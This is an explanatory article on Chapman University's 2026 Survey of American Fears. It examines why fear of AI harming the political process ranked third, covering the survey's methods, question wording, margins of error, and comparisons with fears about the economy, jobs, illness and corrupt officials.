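# Fear of AI's effects on politics in Chapman University's 2026 Survey of American Fears

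## What is the Survey of American Fears, and how does it measure fear?

Chapman University in California reported in October 2026 that 51.9% of American adults are afraid or very afraid of artificial intelligence (AI) harming the political process. This fear ranked third in the university's annual Survey of American Fears, behind corrupt government officials (61.1%) and US involvement in another world war (58%). No fear about AI had reached the top ten before, according to the public-radio report *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (Marketplace, 2026). The percentages come from *アメリカ人が恐れるものトップ10、AIへの不安が初めてランクイン* (Karapaia, 2026), a Japanese news site's account of Chapman's press release.

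### Who runs it, and why

The survey is a project of the Earl Babbie Research Center, a social science institute in Chapman's Wilkinson College of Arts, Humanities, and Social Sciences. Christopher Bader, a Chapman sociology professor, founded the survey and is still one of its lead researchers. The first edition, or wave, was in 2014. The researchers skipped 2020 because of the Covid pandemic and ran the next wave early, in January 2021, as they explain in Chapman University's *What are Americans really afraid of?*. Because of that gap, the 2025 survey was wave 11 and the 2026 survey was wave 12. A survey firm usually collects the answers in the spring, and Chapman publishes them in the fall.

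Chapman runs the survey mainly for academic research, to collect yearly data on what Americans fear, the kinds of people who hold each fear, and the attitudes and behavior that go with it. Bader and three colleagues used five years of these data in the book *Fear Itself*, in which they argue that persistent fear damages people's health and decisions and erodes trust between citizens. The university also has a practical aim. Chapman University's *What Americans Fear Most in 2025* (2025) describes the university's researchers, known as Team Fear, as helping people manage fear in healthy ways.

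### From answers to a ranking

Respondents rate a list of possible fears one by one, rather than naming their own. *Survey of American Fears Methods Report* (Rapoport, Kline and Enterline, 2025) contains the full questionnaire for wave 11. The standard question is "How afraid are you of the following?", with the answers "Very afraid", "Afraid", "Slightly afraid" and "Not afraid". For disasters and wars, "the following" becomes "the following events", and for crimes, respondents rate how afraid they are of being the victim.

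The 2025 list had 67 items in nine blocks, on subjects from pollution and personal finances to sharks and needles. Software shuffled the items within each block so that none gained from always coming first, though it kept some related items together. The blocks mostly stayed in a fixed order. Before reaching them, respondents answered questions about their party, their votes in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections, and their news habits, which may have put politics in their minds. If Chapman kept the same order in 2026, this could have slightly raised the ratings of political fears.

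Chapman ranks the items by share afraid, the percentage of respondents who chose one of the top two answers, "very afraid" or "afraid". In 2025, after weighting, 411 of the 1,015 respondents were very afraid of corrupt government officials and 290 were afraid, for a share afraid of 69.1%. For AI replacing people in the workforce, the only item on the 2025 list that mentioned AI, the counts were 243 and 256, for a share afraid of 49.2%.

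The combined figure for "afraid" and "very afraid" doesn't distinguish between those two answers, or between slight fear and none. For the AI item in 2025, another 29.6% of respondents were slightly afraid.

The choice of cutoff also affects the order. Not having enough money for the future ranked eleventh in Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears 2025* (2025). It would have ranked second if the list had counted only respondents who were very afraid, because 33.2% gave that answer, more than for any other item except corrupt officials. Cyber-terrorism, which ranked fourth, would have dropped well out of the top ten, because only 24.3% were very afraid of it.

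Most of the survey's published percentages describe the whole public, but some describe only part of it. Four items on money and health offered "Doesn't apply to me" in addition to the four standard answers. Of all 1,015 respondents, 32.3% were afraid or very afraid of being unemployed, but the alphabetical edition of Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears 2025* (2025) lists the figure as 44.6%. These figures are consistent only if Chapman excluded the 281 people who answered that unemployment did not apply to them. The 2025 AI item had only the four standard answers, so its percentage covers all respondents.

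A fear's rank also depends on which other fears the survey asks about. A new item that scores high pushes every item below it down a place, even if nobody has become less afraid of anything. Ashley Wendell Kranjac, an associate professor of sociology at Chapman, cautioned in the 2026 release that the top ten "doesn't tell the full story", because many fears had fallen that year while others rose. Tangermann (2026) quoted the remark in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI Than a Loved One Getting*.

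### Who answers the questions

Chapman hires outside firms to find respondents. GfK did this for the first three waves, and SSRS, an American survey company, has done it since. SSRS draws on its Opinion Panel, a standing group of people who have agreed to take surveys. The panel is probability-based, meaning that SSRS recruits members by random sampling and does not let people sign themselves up. Most members come from a random draw of home addresses on the US Postal Service's delivery list, and SSRS recruits others by dialing random prepaid cell phone numbers. Random selection lets statisticians calculate how far a sample is likely to stray from the population, which they cannot do in the same way for a website poll that anyone may join.

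For wave 11, SSRS invited 1,999 panel members by email and collected answers from March 24 to April 8, 2025. It sent up to four reminders and gave each person who finished an electronic gift card. The questionnaire included checks for careless answering, such as an instruction to pick a particular response. 1,021 people completed the survey, and SSRS removed six after reviewing their answers, which left 1,015.

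Everyone took the 2025 survey online and in English, although SSRS can also reach panel members by telephone and in Spanish. In a July 2026 survey on the same panel, 30 of 1,031 respondents answered by phone and 26 in Spanish (SSRS, 2026), together at most about one respondent in twenty. Even if the share of these people who feared something were 20 percentage points higher than the share of everyone else, leaving them out would change the national figure by only about one point.

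The response rate looks more worrying. About half of the invited panel members (51%) completed the survey, but Rapoport and colleagues put the cumulative response rate at 2%. They multiplied the 51% by the much smaller fractions of people who had answered SSRS's original approach and then agreed to join the panel. Nearly all the nonresponse happened at recruitment, before anyone had seen a question about fear. A low rate does not by itself make the results wrong, but it biases them if people who join survey panels have different fears from people who decline and weighting fails to remove the difference.

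Weighting makes some answers count more than others. If the sample has too few young men, for example, each young man's answers get a larger weight. SSRS adjusts the weights until the sample matches the adult population on many characteristics, including age, sex, education, race, region, religion, voter registration and how often people use the internet. It also matches the sample on party identification, which matters for a political fear because a surplus of Democrats or Republicans could distort the result. A separate adjustment uses adults with internet access to represent those without it. But SSRS can weight only on traits it has measured. If anxious people are more willing than others to finish a long questionnaire about fear, the shares will be somewhat too high, and the weights would not correct this.

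Less is public about wave 12. Karapaia reported that Chapman surveyed 1,221 adults online in April 2026, but did not name the survey firm or panel or give a margin of error. SSRS had run every previous wave since the fourth and was still fielding surveys on its Opinion Panel in July 2026, so Chapman probably used the same firm and panel for wave 12, though this is unconfirmed. The sample was slightly larger than the 1,000 to 1,200 that Chapman gives as its usual range. Chapman published the answers about six months after collecting them, so they predate the last months of the 2026 midterm campaign.

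### The margin of error

A different random sample would have given slightly different percentages. The margin of error is the range around a percentage that this kind of chance would produce in 95 of 100 samples. The formula is:

margin = 1.96 × √(d × p(1 − p) / n)

Here n is the number of respondents and p is the share afraid, written as a decimal. The margin is widest when p is 0.5, so survey firms quote that margin for the whole survey. The number 1.96 corresponds to a 95% confidence level.

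The remaining term, d, is the design effect, which measures how much weighting reduces the survey's precision. When some answers count for more than others, the result depends more on fewer people and becomes less stable. SSRS computes d by multiplying the number of respondents by the sum of their squared weights and dividing by the square of the summed weights. If everyone had the same weight, d would be 1. In 2025 it was 1.35, so the 1,015 weighted answers were about as informative as 750 unweighted ones.

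With the 2025 numbers, the formula gives 1.96 × √(1.35 × 0.25 / 1,015), or 0.036. This matches the margin of error that SSRS published, ±3.6 percentage points. Without the design effect, the margin would have been ±3.1 points.

The 2026 sample grew to 1,221 people. If the design effect stayed at 1.35, the margin of error was about ±3.3 percentage points. It could have been a little wider. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,330 people that also used SSRS, lists a design effect of 1.68, which would give Chapman a margin of ±3.6 points.

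| Wave | Respondents | Design effect | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,015 | 1.35 (published) | ±3.6 points (published) |
| 2026 | 1,221 | 1.35 (assumed) | ±3.3 points |
| 2026 | 1,221 | 1.68 (assumed) | ±3.6 points |

In the survey, 51.9% of respondents fear AI's effect on politics. The margin of error is 3.3 points, which gives a range of 48.6% to 55.2%. About half of American adults therefore hold this fear, and they may or may not be a majority.

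The margin of error accounts only for chance in who was selected for the sample. It doesn't measure the other possible sources of error that Rapoport and colleagues list, including who chooses to respond, how a question is worded and whether people report their feelings accurately.

### What a share afraid cannot tell

The share afraid measures how many people are afraid of something, but it is easily misread as a measure of how strong their fear is. According to the full headline of Tangermann's article, Americans are more scared of AI than of a loved one getting cancer. The survey item is about people they love becoming seriously ill and doesn't mention cancer. Its share was 51.8%, compared with 51.9% for AI harming politics, a gap of roughly one respondent out of 1,221. Even a large gap would show only that more people passed the "afraid" mark on one item than on the other, not that any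 particular person fears AI more than illness in the family.

The question also doesn't measure how likely respondents think the feared outcome is. Someone who is sure that AI will corrupt elections may answer "Very afraid", and so may someone who thinks this is unlikely but would be terrible. Other pollsters ask about likelihood directly. In a September 2026 Politico poll that Tangermann cites, roughly two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, but people can believe this without feeling much fear.

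Respondents also don't report how often they think about a fear, although Chapman did ask about the frequency of loneliness, with respondents saying whether they felt left out or isolated often, sometimes, rarely or never. The 2025 questionnaire had about 120 questions, and the median respondent finished in 12 minutes, or around six seconds per question. An answer given that quickly could reflect a daily worry or a thought that the question had just prompted.

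The percentage of people who report a fear doesn't measure whether they act on it. Someone afraid of what AI may do to politics might check where a video came from before sharing it, vote for a candidate who promises regulation, or do nothing. Chapman also collects data on voting and news habits, so researchers can separately analyze whether those habits are linked to particular fears.

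## What did the 2026 survey ask about AI, and in what words?

In 2026 Chapman asked about at least five possible harms from AI: to the political process, the economy, the environment, personal relationships and people's jobs. In 2025 it asked only about jobs. The wording below comes from press reports, not the 2026 questionnaire, and the reports differ slightly.

| Item | Wording in English-language reports | On the 2024 and 2025 lists? |
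|---|---|---|
| Politics item | AI "harming" or "hurting" the political process | No |
| Economy item | AI "hurting the economy" | No |
| Environment item | AI hurting the environment | No |
| Relationships item | AI harming personal relationships | No |
| Workforce item | AI replacing humans at work | Yes |

Marketplace put "harming the political process" and "hurting the economy" in quotation marks, which suggests it copied them from Chapman. Tangermann used "hurting" for both. Ayhan's Turkish version of the release, *Yapay Zekâ Kaygısı Amerikalıların En Büyük Korkuları Arasına İlk Kez Girdi!*, used one verb for both items, but that verb can mean either "harm" or "hurt", so it doesn't show which English wording Chapman used. The two English verbs are so close in meaning that the choice probably made little difference to the answers. The workforce item probably kept its 2025 wording, "Artificial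 Intelligence (AI) replacing people in the workforce".

### Earlier AI items

According to Ayhan's translation, the researchers added separate questions about fears of AI for the first time in 2026. This must refer to the new questions about specific harms, because Chapman had already asked about AI and jobs in 2024 and 2025. The jobs question ranked 24th in Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears 2024* (2024), with 46.8% of respondents afraid. In 2025 the share was 49.2%.

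The table in Chapman University's *Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 10 (2024) and Wave 11 (2025)* (2025) has no 2024 figures for the workforce item or the collapse of the electrical grid. Both blanks are almost certainly omissions, not signs that the items were new in 2025, because the 2024 list has the grid item at 48.8%. The workforce item rose by 2.4 percentage points between the two years, but the rise could easily be chance, because the margin of error on a change between two waves of about 1,000 people each is about five points.

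The workforce item was the only one of the 85 fears in the 2024 survey that mentioned AI, although Chapman University's *Chapman Survey of American Fears 2024 Key Findings* (2024) lists "AI technology" as a separate category. Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears, 2022* (2022) has no item beginning with "AI" or "Artificial intelligence", but Chapman may still have asked about automation before 2024, using words such as "robots" or "computers".

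The politics item did not appear in the two previous waves, so the survey cannot show whether fear of AI harming politics had been growing before April 2026. The closest items on the 2024 list were the outcome of the next presidential election (51.7%) and widespread voter fraud (40.8%), and neither mentioned AI.

### No actor and no method

The politics item combines a cause, AI, with a very broad outcome, harm to the political process, without specifying who would do the harm or how. One respondent might have pictured a faked video of a candidate, and another a chatbot that changes voters' minds. Others might have thought of AI companies' spending on elections, or of government agencies using AI to watch their critics. Chapman would have counted all of them together if they answered "Afraid", including supporters of opposing parties who each expected the other party to do the harm.

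Other pollsters have asked narrower questions. Verasight's *MPSA 2026 Omnibus Survey* (2026), a poll taken in May, asked separately about AI in campaign materials, whether campaigns should disclose their use of AI, and persuasion by AI that lies. Unlike Chapman's politics item, such questions can show which uses of AI trouble people.

Chapman's wording presents AI itself as the cause of harm and names no one using it. This matters because people react differently to AI as a tool and AI as a threat in its own right. Commenting on Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Quinnipiac computer scientist Brian O'Neill said that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about future AI threatening humans. Some of Chapman's respondents may have taken the wording literally, but many probably imagined a person or an organization behind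 the AI.

### Fear of a harm, or belief in it?

The verb "harming" defines AI's effect on politics as bad, so respondents rate only how much it frightens them. The workforce item has no such verb, and someone who thinks that machines should take over dull or dangerous work can read "replacing people in the workforce" as good news and answer "Not afraid". Hardly anyone would welcome harm to the political process. This difference in wording alone could make reported fear somewhat higher for the politics item than for the workforce item, even among people who think equally often about both.

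Polls on jobs show that fear and expectation can differ. In 2024, 64% of Americans surveyed by Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years. In Chapman's survey that year, 46.8% were afraid or very afraid of AI replacing people in the workforce. The two questions aren't identical, but the 17-point gap suggests that many people expect job losses without fearing them much. By June 2026, the share expecting fewer jobs had risen to 71%.

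Some press coverage of the politics item confused fear with belief. *Immer mehr Amerikaner fürchten sich vor KI*, from the news agency pressetext, reported that more than half of respondents see AI as harmful to the political process. Respondents may well believe this, but they told Chapman only that the idea frightens them.

### Broad items and narrow ones

People with many different worries can all report fear on a broad survey item. If respondents were perfectly consistent, everyone who feared faked videos of candidates or persuasion by chatbots would also fear AI harming the political process, and the broad item would score at least as high as any of the specific ones. Real respondents are less consistent. A specific danger can be more vivid than a general one and bring to mind something the general wording did not.

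Chapman's lists contain pairs of items on the same subject, which give some idea of the size of the effect. The same people rated both items in each pair, so differences between samples cannot explain the gaps.

| Broader item | Narrower item | Shares afraid, 2024 | Shares afraid, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming and climate change | Climate change impacting where I live | 47.7% and 38.4% | 48.8% and 41.5% |
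| A terrorist attack | Being the victim of terrorism | 52.7% and 43.3% | 49.9% and 42.0% |

In both pairs, and in both years, the broader item scored seven to nine points higher. If a narrower version of the politics item had scored that much lower, its share would have been about 43% to 45%, too low for the 2026 top ten, where the tenth fear scored 47.3%. This estimate is rough because the narrower items in the table are also more personal, which may explain some of the gap. They concern the respondent's own home or safety, while the politics and workforce items are both about society in general.

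A broadly worded item can still draw a low share. "Technology that I don't understand" is very broad, but only 25.9% of respondents were afraid or very afraid of it in 2025, roughly half the share for the workforce item. It mentions no particular harm, and people who are comfortable with technology can easily dismiss it. The politics item is broad and also explicitly mentions harm, and this combination is the feature of its wording most likely to have raised its rank.

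### Answer options

Some features of the questionnaire affect every fear in much the same way. They can change the 51.9% without doing much to the ranking.

If Chapman kept its standard answer scale in 2026, three of the four options expressed some degree of fear, and a person who was hopeful about AI could say only "Not afraid". The scale had no middle option and no "don't know". Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of American opinion on AI and showed that such choices matter. In a recent Pew survey with a middle option, 37% chose it, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. On Chapman's scale, people with mixed feelings have to choose between "Slightly afraid" and "Afraid", and a small change in mood or wording could move them across the cutoff in either direction. Roser also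 found that more Americans were negative about AI than positive in all five surveys.

The order of the answers may also matter. In the 2025 questionnaire that Rapoport and colleagues published, "Very afraid" always came before "Not afraid". The software sometimes reversed the options for questions about party and ideology, but it had no instruction to do so for the fear items. People who read a list of answers on a screen tend to favor the ones near the start, so this order probably slightly raised the shares who said they were afraid.

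Agreement bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, is less of a concern. It affects agree-or-disagree questions, which Chapman used in 2025 for subjects such as homelessness, religion in government and conspiracy theories. The fear items used "how afraid" wording instead. A careless respondent can still give the same answer all the way down a block, known as straight-lining. This raises the share afraid of every item in the block if the answer is "Afraid" and lowers it if the answer is "Not afraid". SSRS's 2025 checks for careless answering also covered straight-lining.

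### The order of the items

Nearby items can affect how people answer a survey question. In 2025 the workforce item was in a block with items on technology that people don't understand, cyber-terrorism, and the tracking of personal data by companies and by the government. If Chapman added the politics item to this block in 2026, some respondents would have rated government tracking just before it and may have been thinking about officials misusing AI.

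Chapman may instead have put all the AI items in their own block, so that respondents read about five harms from AI in a row. This could have raised reported fear, because each new harm makes the technology look more dangerous. It could also have lowered reported fear of some harms, if people saved "Very afraid" for the one that worried them most. Shuffling the items within the block would not remove these effects.

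The 2026 questionnaire would show the exact wording, answer options and position of the AI items. Chapman releases its complete data sets over time through the Association of Religion Data Archives, an online library of survey data. With the 2026 file, anyone could count the respondents who gave the same answer to every AI item. The effect of the shuffled order will be harder to measure, because the 2025 file's list of variables doesn't include the order in which each person saw the items, and the 2026 file's may not either.

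Measuring the effect of the question's breadth would require an experiment. Chapman could run one, since in 2025 it split its sample at random and asked each half a different question about political violence. It could ask half of a future sample about AI harming the political process and the other half about something narrower, such as campaigns using AI to fake videos of their opponents.

### Hope and worry about technology

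Chapman also asked in 2026 how people felt about several new technologies, letting them express hope as well as worry. The 2025 questionnaire had no such questions. David Brancaccio of Marketplace reported that people were more hopeful than worried about new ways to produce clean energy and about medical advances that help people live longer. They were more worried than hopeful about companies using technology to monitor employees, about genetically engineered babies and about people having romances with AI. Ayhan also mentioned worry about constant surveillance.

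The fear items measure only how afraid people are of something bad, while the hope and worry questions describe a development and let people judge whether it is good or bad. The reports do not give the exact answer options for the hope and worry questions. The results show whether people lean towards hope or worry, but not what percentage are afraid, and the technologies are not included in the ranking of fears.

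The technologies in these reports did not include the use of AI in politics. The survey therefore can't be used to compare the 51.9% who fear harm with the number who hope that AI might improve politics, for instance by helping voters compare candidates. A rough comparison is possible for personal relationships. The fear list had an item on AI harming them, and the technology questions asked about romance with AI without mentioning harm. People still leaned toward worry, so the unease about AI in relationships does not come only from wording that mentions harm.

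## Where did fear of AI harming politics rank against fears for the economy and jobs?

Fear of AI harming the political process ranked third in 2026. Fear of AI harming the economy ranked seventh, and fear of AI replacing people at work ranked between 20th and 25th. The fear about politics led the fear about the economy by 2.2 percentage points, which is small enough to be chance. It led the fear about jobs by at least 4.6 points, which is probably a real difference.

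Ayhan and Karapaia both reported the full top ten from Chapman's release:

| Rank | Fear | Share afraid | Difference from the politics item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Corrupt government officials | 61.1% | +9.2 |
| 2 | The US becoming involved in another world war | 58.0% | +6.1 |
| 3 | AI harming the political process | 51.9% | – |
| 4 | People I love becoming seriously ill | 51.8% | −0.1 |
| 5 (tie) | People I love dying | 50.6% | −1.3 |
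| 5 (tie) | Economic or financial collapse | 50.6% | −1.3 |
| 7 | AI harming the economy | 49.7% | −2.2 |
| 8 | Government tracking of personal data | 48.9% | −3.0 |
| 9 | Biological warfare | 48.2% | −3.7 |
| 10 | A terrorist attack | 47.3% | −4.6 |

The largest drop in the table is the 6.1 points between second and third place. From third place down, each fear's share is within 1.2 points of the next.

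### The other AI fears

Marketplace also reported that fear of AI hurting the environment came just behind fear of high medical bills, which ranked 18th. That probably puts the environmental fear 19th. Fears of AI replacing humans at work and harming personal relationships were also in the top 25, just behind fears of climate change and Iran using nuclear weapons. Marketplace didn't say which of these two AI fears ranked higher.

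Press reports did not give percentages for these three fears, but no fear ranked below tenth can have scored more than 47.3%.

| AI fear | Rank in 2026 | Share afraid |
|---|---|---|
| Harming the political process | 3 | 51.9% |
| Harming the economy | 7 | 49.7% |
| Harming the environment | Probably 19 | 47.3% or less |
| Replacing people in the workforce | Probably 20 to 25 | 47.3% or less |
| Harming personal relationships | Probably 20 to 25 | 47.3% or less |

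The workforce item ranked 24th in 2024, with 46.8%. A 2026 share in the mid-40s would therefore fit both its rank and the ceiling, but this is a guess.

Ranks probably exaggerate the distance between these fears, because many items in the middle of Chapman's lists have almost the same share of respondents. In 2025, for example, a terrorist attack (49.9%), AI replacing workers (49.2%), climate change (48.8%), air pollution (48.3%) and the collapse of the electrical grid (47.1%) were within 2.8 points of each other. A fear can therefore drop ten places or more while losing only a few points. All five AI fears were in the top 25, and the gap between the highest and the lowest may well have been less than ten points.

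### Does politics really outrank the economy?

The same margin of error, about 3.3 points, gives a range of 46.4% to 53.0% for the economy. This overlaps heavily with the range for politics, but the overlap doesn't settle which fear is more common, because the same 1,221 people rated both items. If the sample included too many anxious people, both shares would be too high and the gap between them would hardly change.

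The gap comes entirely from people who feared one harm and not the other. A lead of 2.2 points in a sample of 1,221 means that about 27 more respondents feared only the political harm than feared only the economic harm. That difference would be good evidence of a real gap if the split was 75 to 48, but it could easily be chance if the split was 197 to 170.

The correlation between the two answers, written r, describes how closely they go together. It is 0 if knowing someone's answer to one item is no help in guessing the other, and close to 1 if almost exactly the same people fear both. The margin of error on the gap is:

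margin = 1.96 × √(d × [v₁ + v₂ − 2r√(v₁v₂)] / n)

Here v₁ is p(1 − p) for the politics item, or 0.519 × 0.481, and v₂ is the same for the economy item, or 0.497 × 0.503. As before, n is the number of respondents and d is the design effect. The subtracted term shrinks the margin as the correlation rises. The table again uses the 2025 design effect of 1.35 from Rapoport and colleagues.

| Correlation | Afraid of both | Politics only | Economy only | Margin on the 2.2-point gap |
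|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.8% | 26.1% | 23.9% | ±4.6 points |
| 0.4 | 35.8% | 16.1% | 13.9% | ±3.6 points |
| 0.8 | 45.8% | 6.1% | 3.9% | ±2.1 points |

The lead is larger than its margin of error only if the correlation between the two fears is above about 0.77, which would require roughly 87% of the people who feared AI's effect on politics to also fear its effect on the economy. If the design effect were 1.68, as in the Annenberg survey, the correlation would have to be above 0.82.

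A correlation between 0.4 and 0.8 seems more likely than one that high, and the lead would then usually fall within its margin of error. Politics and the economy are different subjects, and splitting answers into afraid or not afraid lowers the correlation by turning small differences in feeling into different answers. A higher correlation is still possible because the two items have almost the same wording, and respondents may have seen them on the same screen.

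Fear of AI harming politics is still more likely to be the more common of the two fears among Americans. If nothing else were known about them, the probability of this would be about 89% if the correlation between the two fears were 0.4, and about 98% if it were 0.8. These figures account only for sampling error, not for any effect of wording or question order.

Measuring the correlation between the two fears requires individual respondents' answers. Once Chapman releases the 2026 data file, anyone can count the people who feared one harm but not the other, apply the survey weights and replace the assumed correlation with the measured one.

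### The order from third to seventh

The same problem affects all five fears from third to seventh place, which lie within 2.2 points of each other. Even if exactly the same percentage of Americans held each fear, chance would separate the highest from the lowest in a sample of this size. That gap would average about 3.0 points if each pair of fears had a correlation of 0.4, and about 1.7 points if the correlation were 0.8.

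The actual gap of 2.2 points is therefore about what one would expect if there were no real differences. People who worry about AI in politics do not necessarily worry about a parent's health, so many of the correlations between these fears are probably nearer to 0.4 than to 0.8, or even lower. Another sample taken the same week could easily have ranked the loss of a loved one third and AI's effect on politics sixth.

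The politics item almost certainly doesn't belong in second place, because it was 6.1 points below another world war, more than the margin of error even if answers to the two questions were uncorrelated. Government tracking of personal data was only 3.0 points behind the politics item and could have changed places with it. A terrorist attack, in tenth place, was 4.6 points behind, and chance is unlikely to explain that gap.

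The rank of the economy item is less secure. It was 0.8 points ahead of eighth place and 2.4 points ahead of tenth, so in a different sample it might have ranked near the bottom of the top ten or outside it. The finding that about half of Americans fear AI's effect on politics, and about half fear its effect on the economy, is stronger than the finding that two AI fears ranked in the top ten.

Wording could change the items' scores more than chance could. Chapman's broader items on climate and terrorism scored seven to nine points higher than its narrower items on the same topics, which is three to four times the gap between third and seventh place.

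### Are people worried about more than jobs?

Christopher Bader, the survey's founder, said in Chapman's release that Americans are concerned "not just about what AI might mean for their jobs", but also about the political system and the economy. His colleague Seth Benzell, a Chapman economist, said that fears about AI extend well beyond automation and lost jobs to society, politics and the economy as a whole, according to Madata.GR's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στους δέκα μεγαλύτερους φόβους των Αμερικανών για πρώτη φορά* (2026).

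Fear of AI harming politics led fear of its effect on the workforce by at least 4.6 percentage points, and by more if the workforce share was in the mid-40s. The margin of error on that gap would be about 4.6 points if answers to the two items were uncorrelated, and smaller if they were positively correlated. The economy's lead over jobs is less certain. It could be as small as 2.4 points, which would be within the margin of error at a correlation of 0.4. Part of both leads may also come from wording, because the workforce item, unlike the other two, doesn't call AI's effect a harm.

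The survey didn't ask anyone about AI and their own job, although Bader spoke of "their jobs". The workforce item is about people in general, so someone who is retired or expects to keep working can still be very afraid for others. Questions about a person's own job tend to get lower numbers. In a Gallup poll, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% of US workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. Gallup's figure isn't directly comparable with Chapman's, because Gallup asked only workers, and about technology in general. But it suggests that if Chapman had asked about people's own jobs, the lead for politics would have been larger and Bader's point stronger.

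David Brancaccio of Marketplace went further than Bader, saying that the result "isn't 'robots stole my job'" and describing it as worry about AI's systemic effects, both financial and political. The first claim is too strong, because AI replacing workers was still among the 25 most common fears, and probably more than four in ten adults held it. Fear of AI hurting the economy can also be fear about jobs, and Chapman's list didn't separate people who expected mass unemployment from people worried about a stock market crash.

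The published shares also don't show whether the same people hold these fears. Since the workforce share is 47.3% or less, at least 4.6% of adults fear AI harming politics but don't fear that it will replace workers. The real figure could be many times higher. If it is close to the minimum, most people who fear for politics also fear for jobs. If it is much higher, a large group fears AI mainly for political reasons. Bader's phrase "not just" is compatible with either case.

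### More afraid of AI than of cancer?

Tangermann's headline, that Americans are more scared of AI than of a loved one getting cancer, is based on a 0.1-point gap between fear of AI harming politics and fear of loved ones becoming seriously ill. If the correlation between those two answers was 0.4, the margin of error on the gap would be about ±3.6 points, and the probability that more Americans fear the political harm would be about 52%.

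The headline also refers to AI in general, but only the politics item ranked above the illness and death of loved ones. The economy item, at 49.7%, and the other three AI fears ranked below both. A journalist could have used the economy item from the same table to write that Americans fear a loved one's illness more than AI.

Tangermann quoted the illness item correctly but then restated it as a terminal diagnosis, and the headline changed it to cancer. Many serious illnesses are neither cancer nor fatal. A question about cancer might have scored higher because the word is frightening, or lower because it leaves out strokes, dementia and other illnesses that families worry about.

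Marketplace wrote in a subheading that Americans are more afraid of AI than of climate change. That is true of AI's effects on politics and the economy, but Marketplace also reported that fears of AI replacing workers and harming relationships both came just behind climate change.

Karapaia described the same numbers more accurately, writing that the AI fears were nearly as common as fears of a loved one's serious illness or death. That is still striking, because every family faces illness and death, while harm to politics from AI is a new and rather abstract danger.

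Tangermann warned readers to treat the exact ranking with some skepticism, citing Kranjac's caution about the top ten, which concerned change over time. For example, terrorist attacks entered the top ten in 2026 even though the share of people who feared them had fallen from 49.9% to 47.3%.

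## How does it compare with fear of corrupt officials?

In 2026, the share of people who feared corrupt government officials was 9.2 percentage points higher than the share who feared AI harming politics, a gap too large for chance to explain. The published shares don't show how many people hold both fears, so it is harder to say whether the two are really separate.

### Eleven waves in first place

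Fear of corrupt officials has ranked first in every wave since the second, in 2015, when Chapman University's *America's Top Fears 2015* (2015) reported that 58.0% were afraid. The item was "Corruption of Government Officials" in that list and "Corrupt government officials" in later ones. Karapaia described 2026 as its eleventh year in a row in first place, but it was the eleventh wave in a row, over twelve years, because Chapman skipped 2020.

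| Year | Share afraid of corrupt officials | Change from previous wave |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 58.0% | – |
| 2016 | 60.6% | +2.6 |
| 2017 | 74.5% | +13.9 |
| 2018 | 73.6% | −0.9 |
| 2019 | 77.2% | +3.6 |
| 2021 | 79.6% | +2.4 |
| 2022 | 62.1% | −17.5 |
| 2023 | 60.1% | −2.0 |
| 2024 | 65.2% | +5.1 |
| 2025 | 69.1% | +3.9 |
| 2026 | 61.1% | −8.0 |

Three of these changes are clearly larger than chance would produce. The first was an increase in 2017, after Donald Trump's election. *America's Top Fears 2019* (Sheth, 2019) discussed the rise in many fears after 2016 as fear "in the age of Trump". But Chapman also switched survey firms, from GfK to SSRS, between the 2016 and 2017 waves. Fear of not having enough money for the future rose by 10.3 points at the same time, so some of the increase in both fears may come from the change of firm.

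The share of Americans afraid of corrupt officials peaked in January 2021, the month of the attack on the US Capitol. By the spring of 2022 it had dropped to 62.1%, only 1.9 points above the share afraid of a loved one becoming seriously ill, according to Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 8* (2022).

The 8-point fall in 2026 is also well outside the margin of error for a change between those two waves, about 4.6 points. Yet Americans don't seem to think that government has become less corrupt. In a Gallup poll, 89% called government corruption widespread, the highest level in two decades (Williams, 2026, *More Americans than ever say government corruption is ‘widespread,’ poll finds*). Several unrelated fears fell about as much. Fear of economic collapse, for instance, dropped by 7.6 points. The decline in fear of corrupt officials may therefore have had little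 to do with corruption itself.

Fear of corrupt officials fell between 2025 and 2026, which brought it closer to fear of AI's effects on politics. If fear of corruption had stayed at its 2025 level, its lead would have been 17.2 points.

### Is the 9.2-point lead real?

The formula for the margin of error on a gap between two items also works here, with v₁ = 0.611 × 0.389 for corruption and v₂ = 0.519 × 0.481 for AI harming politics. If answers to the two items were unrelated, the margin would be about ±4.5 points, half of corruption's lead. With the Annenberg survey's larger design effect, it would be ±5.1 points.

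The margin of error would be wider if people who feared corruption tended not to fear AI's effect on politics. That seems unlikely, and even in the most extreme case, the margin would be only ±6.0 points. In the sample, about 112 more people feared corruption but not AI's effect on politics than the reverse.

Corruption's first place is less certain than its lead over the AI politics item. It was only 3.1 points ahead of US involvement in another world war, and that gap would have a margin of error of about ±3.5 points if the correlation between answers to the two items were 0.4.

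### Why Americans fear corrupt officials

Steven Pfaff, the Chapman sociologist who studies fear of corrupt officials for the survey, attributed it in Chapman University's key findings (2025) to a perception that money has distorted politics and that powerful interests get their way at the expense of voters and the public good. He gave a similar explanation in Chapman University's *Corruption, Nuclear Threats, and Economic Instability Dominate National Fears in 2024* (2024), calling the result a sign of "profound mistrust".

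The 2024 questionnaire had extra questions about corruption to find out why the fear is so common. According to Chapman's key findings for that year, respondents saw corruption at every level of government, though somewhat less at the local level. The researchers argue that the public uses the word more broadly than its legal definition, which covers payments or favors in exchange for political advantages. Many Americans also count the legal influence of rich and well-organized groups. This could explain why the fear is so widespread in a country that experts generally rate as having relatively little corruption.

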